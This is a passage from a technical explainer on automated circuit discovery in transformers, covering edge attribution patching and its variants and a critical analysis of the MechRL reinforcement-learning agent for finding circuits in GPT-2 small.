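Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids nearly all of those passes. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) derived it from attribution patching, a method Neel Nanda had described for estimating the effect of a patch without performing it.

Consider the edge from component *u* to component *v*. The input to *v* is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. If *a*ᵤ is the output of *u* on the clean prompt and *a*ᵤ′ its output on the corrupted prompt, then patching this edge shifts the input to *v* by *a*ᵤ′ − *a*ᵤ. Let *L* be the metric, for example the logit difference, and let *g*ᵥ be the gradient of *L* with respect to the input to *v*, measured on the clean run. The gradient says how fast *L* would change if each number in that input were nudged slightly. A first-order Taylor expansion assumes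 that this rate stays the same over the whole shift, which gives

*L*(patched) − *L*(clean) ≈ (*a*ᵤ′ − *a*ᵤ) · *g*ᵥ.

The right-hand side is the edge's attribution score. Suppose the output of *u* is (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.4, 0.1). The shift is (−2, 1), so the score is −2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = −0.7. Patching the edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.7.

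This saves computation because *g*ᵥ does not depend on *u*. Every edge into *v* adds to the same sum, so they all share one gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 sources (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 places where edges arrive (three for each head, one for each MLP, and the output). Two forward passes, on the clean and corrupted prompts, give all 157 differences. One backward pass, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training, gives all 445 gradients. The 32,491 scores are then dot products of vectors already in memory. In practice, the program sums each edge's score over token positions and averages it over many pairs of prompts.

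Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, greater-than and docstring, a task in which a four-layer model without MLPs completes the documentation of a Python function. EAP matched the hand-built circuits best on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence was better on the third.

This result is strange because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC performs. It uses less compute, but the approximation is not very good. On the docstring task, attribution scores were only weakly related to real patching effects (*R*² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large. When the researchers gradually moved the activation on one badly misjudged edge from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference rose at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. Poor estimates can still put edges in roughly the right order, which may be all that EAP needs.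 Agreement with hand-built circuits may also be too crude a test to reveal the errors.

EAP's scores for IOI make sense for the best-understood parts of the circuit. Edges from name movers mostly have negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference, and edges from negative name movers mostly have positive scores. But scores for edges from earlier parts of the circuit, such as the S-inhibition and induction heads, centre on zero. EAP seems to be better at finding the heads that write the answer than the earlier heads that determine it.

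### Where the gradient is flat

A tangent line taken where the function is flat can't show the effect of larger changes. In the three-edge example, the clean inputs to D add up to 4, but D's output stops rising at 2. A small change to any input leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and EAP scores all three edges 0, even though corrupting all three would destroy the output.

If the metric is KL divergence from the full model, EAP gives every edge a score of 0, whatever the model. The divergence is at its minimum of 0 when nothing is patched, so its gradient there is also zero. EAP therefore can't use the metric that worked best for ACDC on IOI and greater-than, and Syed and colleagues used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

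*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a widely used remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Its score replaces the gradient at the clean input with an average of gradients taken along the straight line between the two inputs:

score(*u* → *v*) = (*a*ᵤ′ − *a*ᵤ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ *g*ᵥ(*k*/*m*), for *k* = 1, ..., *m*.

Here *g*ᵥ(*t*) is the gradient when the model receives a blend of the two prompts' embeddings, with a share *t* from the clean prompt and the rest from the corrupted one. At *t* = 1 the blend is the clean prompt, so EAP is the special case *m* = 1. The original experiments used five steps, which takes about five times as many gradient computations as EAP, but the total is still small and does not grow with the number of edges.

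If the three inputs to D grow in proportion to *t*, their total is 4*t*. The output rises until *t* reaches 0.5 and is flat after that, so the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, an average of 0.5. Edge A gets −2 × 0.5 = −1, and B and C get −0.5 each. These scores add up to −2, which is the change in the output when all three inputs are corrupted. With only five steps, two of the five points lie on the rising part, so the average is 0.4 and the scores add up to −1.6. This still ranks A first, whereas EAP could not distinguish the edges from one another or from edges that do nothing.

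In tests on six tasks, EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP did, although both methods' circuits shared many components with hand-built ones. This is a good reason not to judge a search mainly by how well it recovers known circuits, since a circuit can share many components with a known one and still fail to do the task.

The straight line passes through vectors that do not correspond to any word, such as the one halfway between the embeddings of "John" and "Alice", and that did not occur in the model's training. Syed and colleagues suspected that these blended vectors caused the worst errors they examined, all of which involved edges from the embedding. EAP-GP, a later method, replaces the straight line with a path that it adapts to the model step by step. According to Seth and colleagues, EAP-GP takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps, and they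 still recommend EAP-IG as the default in CircuitKIT.

### From scores to a circuit

ACDC returns a circuit directly, but attribution methods only return a list of edge scores. The simplest way to turn the list into a circuit is to keep the *k* edges with the highest absolute scores, as Syed and colleagues did. Because the scores are absolute, the circuit can include negative components as well as positive ones. Researchers who want a circuit of components can first convert the edge scores into component scores. *Beyond Patching* (2026), for instance, sums the absolute scores of all the edges that touch each component.

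Keeping the top *k* edges can include some that have no effect. When ablated edges carry corrupted values, an edge contributes only if it lies on an unbroken path from the input to the output. Suppose the edge from X to Y scores 0.9 but the only edge out of Y scores 0.2. A cutoff at 0.5 keeps the first and drops the second, so what X sends to Y never reaches the output.

A greedy procedure from the EAP-IG paper avoids such dead ends. It starts with only the output node in the circuit. At each step, it considers the edges leading into nodes already in the circuit and adds the one with the highest absolute score, along with the component it comes from. Every edge in the circuit then has a route to the output, though some may still lack a route from the input and need pruning. However, the procedure can take a long time to add a high-scoring edge, like the one from X to Y, if that edge reaches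 the output only through a low-scoring one.

Researchers still have to choose the circuit's size. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, uses binary search to find the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target performance. With 32,491 edges, this takes about 15 tests. But binary search assumes that adding edges never makes the circuit worse, and negative components break that assumption. If performance rises above the target, falls below it and rises again as edges are added, the search may settle on a circuit much larger than necessary.

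The two families also work well together. Syed and colleagues ran EAP on the docstring task to discard the least important edges and then ran ACDC on the rest, which recovered the hand-built circuit better than EAP alone. The edges that remain after the first, fast ranking are called the candidate set. Restricting the slower search to this set makes it practical, but it can't recover an edge that the ranking has discarded.

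### Later variants

**Relevance patching (RelP)** (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the form of the attribution score but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, partly because the model multiplies and rescales activations at every layer. In RelP, the forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the factor by which each layer normalises its input.

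Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models and found the largest gains for MLPs and the residual stream. For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and real patching effects was 0.006 with ordinary attribution patching, no better than random numbers, and 0.956 with RelP. RelP needs no more passes than EAP. However, holding the attention weights constant stops gradients from flowing back through the queries and keys that produced them. The S-inhibition heads act mainly through the name movers' queries, so a strict version of this rule would miss their most important route to the output.

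The direction of patching matters here too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses RelP with the gradient taken on the corrupted input, which estimates the effect of restoring a clean activation. In the three-edge example, ordinary gradients taken on the corrupted input give scores of 2, 1 and 1. Each score equals the effect of restoring that edge alone, so the flat region is no longer a problem. But the scores add up to 4, while restoring all three edges raises the output by only 2.

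**Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T)**, described in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), uses no gradients. It splits a head's output into a "relevant" part β, the output's difference from its average, and an "irrelevant" part γ, the average itself. It then carries the two parts through the model separately. A linear layer multiplies each part by its weights, then divides its constant term between the results in proportion to their size. If the parts are 3 and 1 after the multiplication and the constant is 2, the relevant part becomes 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and the irrelevant part 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

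CD-T starts from the output, finds the heads whose relevant part has the greatest influence, prunes the unnecessary ones, and makes the remaining heads the targets of the next round. For targets inside the model, it measures influence as the size of β divided by the size of γ, ignoring sign, which helps it find negative name movers. Hsu and colleagues reported an average AUC of 97% against the hand-built circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstring, and CD-T ran in seconds while ACDC often took hours. They compared CD-T with ACDC and plain EAP but not with EAP-IG, and only on circuits made of attention heads. They also describe the decomposition as free of approximation. β and γ do always add up to the real activation, but how to divide a product of the two parts is a convention, and attention involves many such products.

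**Position-aware attribution** addresses a problem with adding up an edge's scores over the whole prompt. If an edge scores 100 at one token and −100 at another, the sum is 0 and the edge looks irrelevant. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured how often this matters for IOI in GPT-2 small. The researchers ranked the edges twice, once taking absolute values before summing over positions and once after. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for lists made with the same method from different data samples.

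Their method scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges that run between positions through the attention heads. To score one of these added edges, it computes how the head's output would change if a single query, key or value were replaced with its corrupted version, then multiplies that change by the gradient at the head's output. Prompts of different lengths complicate this, because the fifth token of one may not correspond to the fifth token of another. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to divide the prompts into matching spans, so that "war" in one prompt lines up with "Black Plague" in another.

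On the greater-than task, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary circuits but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this difference comes from how *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* counts edges, since an ordinary circuit has to include each of its edges at every position. These copies still make an ordinary circuit harder to understand, because most of them may do nothing.

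### Starting afresh for every behaviour

None of these methods learns from one search to the next. After finding a circuit for IOI, ACDC starts again from the whole model for the greater-than task, and the attribution methods compute a new set of scores. Reusing information from earlier searches could save a lot of time compared with ACDC, but much less compared with EAP, which scores every edge in only three passes. A learned search therefore has to beat the gradient methods mainly on the quality of its circuits.

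The methods also evaluate edges individually. EAP estimates the effect of changing a single edge while all the others stay intact, and RelP makes the same kind of estimate more accurately. EAP-IG changes the whole input gradually, but it still gives each edge its own score and doesn't record which edges can replace which. ACDC accounts for its earlier removals, but it tests only the next cut and can't make one that causes a small loss now but leads to a better circuit later. In the three-edge example, cutting any single edge from the intact model changes nothing, and three separate scores can't show that A alone is enough, or that B and C together can replace it.

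## A reinforcement-learning agent that picks attention heads

An agent that learned from earlier searches could start each new one with a good guess. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, tried to train such an agent for GPT-2 small. In the first version, dated 25 May 2026, the agent picks whole attention heads. Khadka later replaced it with an agent that removes edges, but the head-picking agent is easier to follow. How good its results look depends heavily on what they are compared with.

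### One episode

Khadka trained the agent on two tasks, IOI and induction. In an induction task, the model has to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "B" followed "A" the first time, the model should predict "B" after the next "A".

An episode is one attempt at one task, and goes like this:

1. The policy gives each of the 144 heads a probability, and the agent picks one head at random according to those probabilities.
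2. The program zero-ablates that head and measures how much worse the model gets at the task and at predicting ordinary text.
3. The agent receives a reward based on the two measurements, and the result becomes part of what it knows.
4. The agent picks again, up to 50 times in all.

The reward for a head *h* is contrastive, meaning that it compares two kinds of damage:

*r*(*h*) = damage to the task − damage to ordinary text prediction.

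Without the second term, the agent could earn a high reward by finding a head that the model needs for everything. Suppose ablating one head does 3.0 units of damage to the task and 2.8 to ordinary text, while ablating another does 2.0 and 0.1. The first head would earn the higher reward on task damage alone, but the contrastive reward is 0.2 for the first head and 1.9 for the second, which is more specialised. The net score of Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrects for the same problem by subtracting damage to other tasks.

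The subtraction probably also helps with zero ablation, which can do damage just because later components are adapted to a head's usual output. Much of that damage should also occur on ordinary text and cancel out. However, the second term also penalises heads that perform the task but are useful elsewhere, such as induction heads. Language models predict later tokens in a long text better than earlier ones, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) links much of this improvement to induction heads. Ablating one should therefore hurt ordinary prediction too, which lowers the reward for picking it.

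### The policy-gradient identity

Training adjusts the policy's weights, θ, but it cannot directly differentiate the reward with respect to θ because picking a head is a discrete choice.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard solution. Let a trajectory τ be the full record of an episode (every state, action and reward), *R*(τ) its total reward, and *p*_θ(τ) the probability that the current policy produces it. Training tries to maximise the expected reward,

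*J*(θ) = Σ *p*_θ(τ) *R*(τ),

where the sum runs over all trajectories. With 144 heads and 50 picks there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ of them, so the agent can only estimate the gradient of *J* from a sample. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Differentiating the sum gives ∇*J* = Σ *R*(τ) ∇*p*_θ(τ). This is not yet an average over trajectories that the policy produces, so sampling can't estimate it.
2. By the chain rule, ∇log *p* = ∇*p* / *p*, and therefore ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*. Substituting this puts the probability back into the sum and turns it into an average: ∇*J* = E[*R*(τ) ∇log *p*_θ(τ)].
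3. The probability of a trajectory is a product of three things: the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the probability of each state that follows. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ. The others have a gradient of zero.

This leaves the policy-gradient identity,

∇*J*(θ) = E[ *R*(τ) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ],

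where π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ. In words, run some episodes, then make every action in them more probable in proportion to the episode's reward.

The third step makes the method usable on a language model. The agent needs only a number for each ablation, not a gradient through GPT-2 as EAP does.

As a small example of the identity, suppose the agent picks one of three heads and earns a reward of 2 for head 1 and 0 for the others. The policy stores one preference per head and turns the preferences into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides each by the total. All three heads start with a probability of 1/3. The gradient of log π with respect to the preferences is 1 minus the probability for the chosen head, and the negative of its probability for every other head. If the agent picks head 1, the update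 is 2 × (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) = (1.33, −0.67, −0.67). If it picks head 2 or 3, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. Since the agent picks head 1 a third of the time, the average update is (0.44, −0.22, −0.22), which equals the gradient of the expected reward computed directly. Adding this average update to the preferences raises head 1's probability from 0.33 to 0.49.

### Deciding which pick deserves the credit

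Learning with the plain identity is slow because it credits every pick with the whole episode's reward. If the fortieth pick finds an important head, the 39 useless picks before it and the ten picks after it also become more probable. These errors average out eventually, but that can take a very large number of episodes.

One improvement is to leave out rewards that came before each pick, since the pick can't have caused them. This doesn't bias the gradient. Action probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π over the policy's own choices is zero, and multiplying ∇log π by a reward that is already fixed keeps the average at zero.

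Another is to judge each pick against what the policy would normally have achieved from the same state. The difference is the advantage,

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *Q* is the expected future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*, and *V* is the expected future reward averaged over the policy's choices. In the three-head example *V* is 0.67, so head 1 has an advantage of 1.33 and the other two have −0.67. The average update stays the same, but the agent now learns something from a bad pick as well.

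Nobody knows *V* exactly, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. One can then estimate the advantage of a single pick from the reward and the critic's opinion before and after:

δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ),

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the critic expected 3.0 more reward before the pick, the pick earned 1.9, and the critic expects 1.5 afterwards, then with γ = 1 the estimate is 1.9 + 1.5 − 3.0 = 0.4. This estimate varies little from run to run but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. Using all the rewards that actually followed avoids the critic's bias but is much noisier. Generalised advantage estimation, a common compromise, adds up this δ and the later ones with steadily shrinking weights.

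### PPO's clipped update

Collecting a batch of episodes takes a lot of compute, because every pick means running the language model again. Taking many gradient steps on the same batch saves compute, but the batch records what the old policy did. After a few steps, the new policy may behave so differently that the estimated advantages no longer apply, and further steps can then make the policy much worse.

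Khadka used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used way of limiting the damage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the ratio

ρₜ = π_new(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π_old(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

which shows how much more probable the new policy makes an action. It starts at 1. PPO then maximises the average of

min( ρₜ*A*ₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ₜ ),

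where the clip function pushes any ratio outside the range back to its nearest end. A typical ε is 0.2, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the old policy picked head 5.5 with probability 0.10, and the pick had an advantage of 1. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases the objective from 1 to 1.2. Raising it to 0.15 would give 1.5 without clipping, but the clipped term stays at 1.2, and the objective uses the smaller of the two. The gradient from this pick is then zero, so the pick stops pushing the probability up until the agent collects a new batch.

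Because PPO takes the minimum of the two terms, clipping removes the gradient only when a pick's probability has already moved past the clipping limit in the direction its advantage favors. Suppose the pick had an advantage of −1, but updates driven by other picks raised its probability from 0.10 to 0.15. The unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, and its gradient still pushes the probability back down.

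In each round of training, the program runs the current policy to collect a batch of episodes and computes the advantages. It then makes several passes over the batch, updating the policy with the clipped objective and training the critic to predict the returns, before discarding the batch. Designers can add a bonus for spreading probability across actions, so that the policy doesn't settle on a few too early.

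Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. The negative average was mostly due to a very bad result on one task.

### Training and best-of-K planning

Khadka trained one policy on both tasks for 200,000 steps, or 4,000 episodes if each runs to its full 50 picks. The policy also receives a task label, so it can learn to pick heads differently for induction and IOI.

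At test time Khadka also used what MechRL calls best-of-K planning, which runs the trained policy K times on the task and keeps the run with the highest reward. The runs differ because the policy samples its actions. The term "planning" is used loosely here, since the agent does not look ahead or compare possible futures. Keeping the best of several runs will improve the results of any search that involves chance, even one that has learned nothing.

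The yardstick for all this is an oracle, which ablates every head and ranks the heads by reward.

### Heads that the agent misses

On induction, the agent never picked head 6.9, a known induction head, even though it had 50 picks and the oracle ranks that head 15th of 144. A policy that earns its reward from the most damaging heads gains little by finding moderately damaging ones. A researcher who wants to understand the mechanism would prefer the full ranking.

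The oracle's ranking also has limits. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) found that ablating all five of GPT-2 small's recognised induction heads together does not abolish induction. Using only the model's weights, the study compared what each component writes to the residual stream with what every later component reads from it, and grouped the heads into communities. Ablating the whole community that contains the five induction heads destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. Much of the behaviour therefore depends on heads that a list of the obvious induction heads would miss, and that ablating heads one at a time might miss too.

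On IOI, the method has trouble with the name movers, which write the answer but look unimportant when ablated one at a time because other heads take over. Khadka gives the loss from ablating a single name mover as 5%, but that figure comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. This makes the problem worse for a method that tests single heads, because if removing all three does so little, the reward for finding any one of them is unlikely to stand out.

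### Transfer to a new task

Docstring, the Python documentation task, is the more interesting test because the agent never trained on it. A policy that had learned how to search, not just which heads to pick for two tasks, should do well on it.

| Search on docstring | Score |
|---|---|
| Random picks | 1.395 |
| Policy, unaided | 1.467 |
| Policy, best of 5 runs | 2.103 |
| Policy with the label for induction | 2.178 |
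| Oracle | 2.175 |

The unaided policy barely beats random picking. It closes 9% of the gap between random picks and the oracle. With best-of-5 it closes 91%, and with the induction label it closes the whole gap. (A search over single heads can't really beat the best single head, so the tiny lead over the oracle must come from variation in the measurements.)

Khadka's headline score for docstring is 2.195. This is close to the result with the induction label and well above the unaided 1.467, so it is best read as the score of a policy given a hint.

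The hint is informative because docstring resembles induction. In both tasks, the model has to look up something earlier in the text and continue the pattern. Given the induction label, the policy presumably picks the heads it learned to pick for induction, and at least one of them also matters a great deal for docstring. This overlap is a finding about GPT-2 small, but exploiting it doesn't require a learned search procedure. Someone could list the best heads for induction and try those first. Khadka's results would be more convincing if they included a comparison with this simpler method.

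The gap between 1.467 and 2.178 suggests that the agent relies on the label to identify the type of task and mostly doesn't infer it from ablation results. Ideally, it would ablate a few heads, detect that the results look like induction, and change its picks accordingly. It has the information to do this, since it observes the result of every ablation.

### The cost of trying every head

Ablating each of GPT-2 small's heads once takes 144 evaluations and gives the oracle's ranking. Best-of-5 with 50 picks per run allows up to 250 evaluations, so the agent can use 74% more evaluations than this exhaustive search and still produce a worse result.

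The random baseline further tilts the comparison in the policy's favor. The baseline's score is 1.395 whether the policy gets one run or five, so random picking apparently got only one. A rough calculation, which is not from Khadka, suggests how much this matters. Suppose that a run's score is the highest reward it finds and that a random run tests 50 different heads. One run then has a 35% chance of including the best head (50/144), and five independent runs have an 88% chance of including it at least once (1 − (94/144)⁵).

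One can go a step further. If random runs average 1.395 and the best head is worth 2.175, the runs that miss the best head must average about 0.98. Even if best-of-5 did no better than that whenever all five runs missed, it would average

0.88 × 2.175 + 0.12 × 0.98 ≈ 2.03.

The policy's best-of-5 score is 2.103. On these assumptions, its lead over random picking falls from 0.71 to at most 0.07, about the same as its lead with a single run. Nearly all of the improvement from best-of-5 would then come from having five tries.

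If each of the 200,000 training steps is one ablation, training used nearly 700 times as many ablations as the 288 needed to test every head on both training tasks. A policy can only make up for this by using fewer ablations than exhaustive search on later tasks, and best-of-5 uses more.

In the best case, the agent runs once with the right label and needs at most 50 ablations. A user who doesn't know which label fits could try both with at most 100, still fewer than 144. But at 94 ablations saved per task, it would take more than 2,100 new tasks to save as many ablations as the training used, and all of them would have to resemble one of the two training tasks.

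Exhaustive testing of single heads isn't new either. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* includes experiments that ablate every head, one at a time, in small models. The number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of heads, so a model with 1,000 heads needs 1,000 ablations.

### Bottlenecks and circuits

Khadka concedes that the method does not find whole circuits, only single-head bottlenecks, which are heads whose removal alone badly damages performance on the task. Some circuits consist largely of such heads, and the agent can find those circuits. But if two heads can each do the job alone, the reward for either is near zero, because removing one leaves the other to do the job. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem with patching in one direction only.

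The reward also doesn't depend on how the heads connect. The agent could pick an S-inhibition head and a duplicate-token head without any evidence that one feeds the other, or that the two together are enough to perform the task. Its output is a short list of heads that hasn't been tested for faithfulness. Matching the oracle doesn't fix this, because the oracle ranks heads by the same single-head reward.

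This is also why reinforcement learning helps so little here. The damage from ablating a single head is the same whichever heads the agent tried before, so the order of the picks doesn't matter. The problem becomes much harder once ablations accumulate. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, so an agent that learned which combinations to try could avoid far more tests than one that learns which of 144 heads to try first.

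## A reinforcement-learning agent that removes edges

By late June 2026, Khadka had rewritten MechRL. The new agent starts with a large set of edges and removes them until it decides to stop. The remaining edges form the circuit. Cuts are permanent, so each choice affects later ones, unlike in the first version. The agent's output is also a real candidate circuit with a measured faithfulness.

### The candidate set

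The agent searches only 3,000 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. The gradient method EAP-IG first scores every edge, and the program keeps those with the highest absolute scores as candidates. All other edges carry their corrupted values throughout, and the agent can't restore them. This cuts the number of possible circuits from a 9,781-digit number to a 904-digit number.

This limits how faithful the result can be, because even the full set of 3,000 edges leaves out most of the model. Khadka uses the KL version of faithfulness, in which a perfect copy scores 1, and calls the score of the whole candidate set the ceiling. Across the prompt variants used in training, the ceiling is 0.93 to 0.99 for IOI, 0.95 to 0.98 for greater-than and 0.85 to 0.92 for docstring. Khadka describes 3,000 as the smallest set whose ceiling reaches 0.9 for every behaviour, but at least one docstring variant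 falls short.

A circuit can also score above the ceiling, for instance when removing an edge from a negative component brings the output closer to the full model's. One of Khadka's circuits scores 0.94 with a ceiling of 0.92.

Another problem is that the ranking and the reward use different metrics. For the training behaviours, EAP-IG estimates each edge's effect on the task's own metric, such as the logit difference between the two names in IOI. The reward uses KL divergence, which covers every possible next token. An edge that affects the probabilities of other tokens but not the logit difference may rank too low to reach the agent.

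### What the agent observes and does

Before each action, the agent receives a description of the candidate set and of its progress so far:

| Part of the state | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Edge features | 16 numbers per edge | Signed attribution score, rank, layers and types of the two components, distance between the layers, and whether the edge feeds a query, key or value |
| Node features | 7 numbers per component | Layer, type, number of candidate edges leaving it, and the sum of their absolute scores |
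| Mask | 1 number per edge | Whether the edge is still present |
| Global features | 6 numbers | Share of the action limit used, current faithfulness, share of edges left, last change in faithfulness, ceiling, and distance from the target |

The edge and node features stay fixed throughout an episode. They include no head numbers, so the edges from heads 9.6 and 9.9 to the output differ only in their scores and ranks. The state also lacks the task label used in the first version of MechRL. These omissions make it hard for the policy to memorise a list of heads for IOI, and encourage it to use properties that edges have in every behaviour. The policy could still recognise a training behaviour indirectly, perhaps from its ceiling, which is constant and may be unique to that behaviour.

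The agent can take three kinds of action:

- stop, and return the current circuit;
- cut a batch of 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges;
- cut every remaining edge out of one component.

After each cut, the program patches the removed edges and measures the new faithfulness with one forward pass, however many edges the agent cut. The episode ends when the agent stops or has taken 150 actions. Cutting one edge per action would still leave 2,850 edges after 150 actions, so the agent has to remove many edges at once to reach a small circuit.

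ACDC would need 3,000 passes to test each candidate edge once. MechRL avoids many of these passes by making large cuts, but it learns less about each edge. If faithfulness drops after a cut of 30 edges, the agent can't tell which edges were responsible or restore any of them, so unlike ACDC, it has to predict which cuts will be harmful before making them.

### The reward

The reward comes from a potential, a number that rates any circuit by its size and faithfulness:

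Φ(*f*, *k*) = *w*(1 − *k*/*K*) − λ max(0, τ − *f*).

Here *f* is the circuit's faithfulness, *k* the number of edges left, *K* the size of the candidate set and τ the target faithfulness. The first term rises as the circuit shrinks. The second is a penalty that applies only when faithfulness is below τ, so raising faithfulness further above τ doesn't increase the reward.

Khadka sets *w* = 1, λ = 5 and *K* = 3000, and sets τ to each behaviour's ceiling. Most docstring circuits could not reach a shared target of 0.95, while a circuit for an IOI variant with a ceiling of 0.99 could meet that target and still fall short of its ceiling. With these settings, the full candidate set has a potential of 0.

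Cutting 30 edges raises the first term by 30/3000 = 0.01. Falling 0.002 below the faithfulness target lowers the potential by 5 × 0.002 = 0.01, which cancels the gain. Khadka describes the target as a near-hard constraint, but with these weights the agent can still trade faithfulness for a smaller circuit. If the target is 0.95, a circuit of 900 edges that meets it has a potential of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A circuit of 600 edges with a faithfulness of 0.93 has the same potential, 0.8 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.7.

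For each cut, the agent receives the change in potential:

*r*ₜ = Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ.

Stopping earns a reward of 0. Khadka also specifies a penalty of 0.01 for cutting an edge that is already gone, but the network excludes such edges from its choices, so the penalty should rarely matter.

Here is a made-up episode with a target of 0.95:

| Action | Edges left | Faithfulness | Potential | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
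| Start | 3,000 | 0.95 | 0.00 | |
| Cut 30 edges | 2,970 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cut a component with 300 edges | 2,670 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Cut 30 edges | 2,640 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Stop | 2,640 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The rewards add up to 0.12, the potential of the final circuit. This is true of any episode, because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

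(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + ... + (Φ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = Φ_T − Φ₀.

This sum telescopes, and Φ₀ is 0, so the undiscounted total depends only on the final circuit. A temporary loss of faithfulness does not lower this total if later cuts make up for it.

The component D from the earlier example receives 2 from A, 1 from B and 1 from C, and its output can't exceed 2. If faithfulness is D's output divided by 2, with a target of 1 and *K* = 3, cutting A, B or C first gives a reward of 1/3. After cutting A, any further cut halves the output, which brings a penalty of 2.5 and a gain of only 1/3, so the agent should stop and keep B and C. If it cuts B first, it can also cut C without lowering the output, for a total reward of 2/3. The first reward is the same for A and B, but a policy trained on total reward can learn to cut B first, which ACDC can't.

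### What the shaping theorem covers

Khadka justifies this reward by citing a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards to guide its learning. Shaping can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment in which an agent rode a bicycle in circles because it was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away.

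Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer keeps the base reward *R*, which defines the real task, and adds

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

for each move from state *s* to state *s*′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Over an episode of *T* steps, the discounted extra rewards telescope to

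γ^*T* Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The agent's actions don't affect this term, so the extra rewards can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

The potential has to be zero in every terminal state because no later step subtracts it, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Otherwise, a final term is left over, which *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes as a bias that can change the best policy.

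MechRL's reward differs from the theorem's in three ways:

- It has no separate base reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restricts the guarantee to shaping that adds to a task reward and doesn't replace it.
- The final potential isn't zero. In fact, the leftover term is MechRL's whole objective. With a final potential of zero and no base reward, every circuit would earn the same total.
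- The change in potential contains no γ, although Khadka trains with a discount of 0.99.

Without discounting, the first two differences are harmless. Suppose the base reward gives Φ_T once, when the agent stops, and the potential then drops to zero. Stopping gives Φ_T from the base reward and 0 − Φ_T from shaping, which sum to the 0 that Khadka assigns to stopping. For each cut, the agent still receives the change in potential. So MechRL's reward is a shaped version of a simpler one that depends only on the final circuit, and the best circuit is the same under both. The shaped version is easier to learn from because the agent gets feedback after every cut instead of once after up to 150 actions.

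The discount of 0.99 breaks this equivalence. A reward on the 150th action counts for only 22% as much as one on the first, so the agent has an incentive to make its gains early. For example, one run might cut 30 edges in each of 80 actions, stay on target, and stop at 600 edges, for an undiscounted total of 0.80. Another might take all 150 actions, remove an average of 17 edges per action, and end on target with 450 edges, for a total of 0.85. If each run makes its gains at a steady rate, the discounted totals are about 0.55 and 0.44, so training would favour the first run even though its circuit is larger.

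Setting the discount γ to 1 would fix this, and the 150-action limit would keep the total reward finite. Putting γ into the change in potential wouldn't fix it, because a discounted base reward also favours finishing early. The claim that the reward leaves the optimal circuit unchanged holds only without discounting, but how much discounting affects Khadka's circuits is unknown.

### One network for any set of edges

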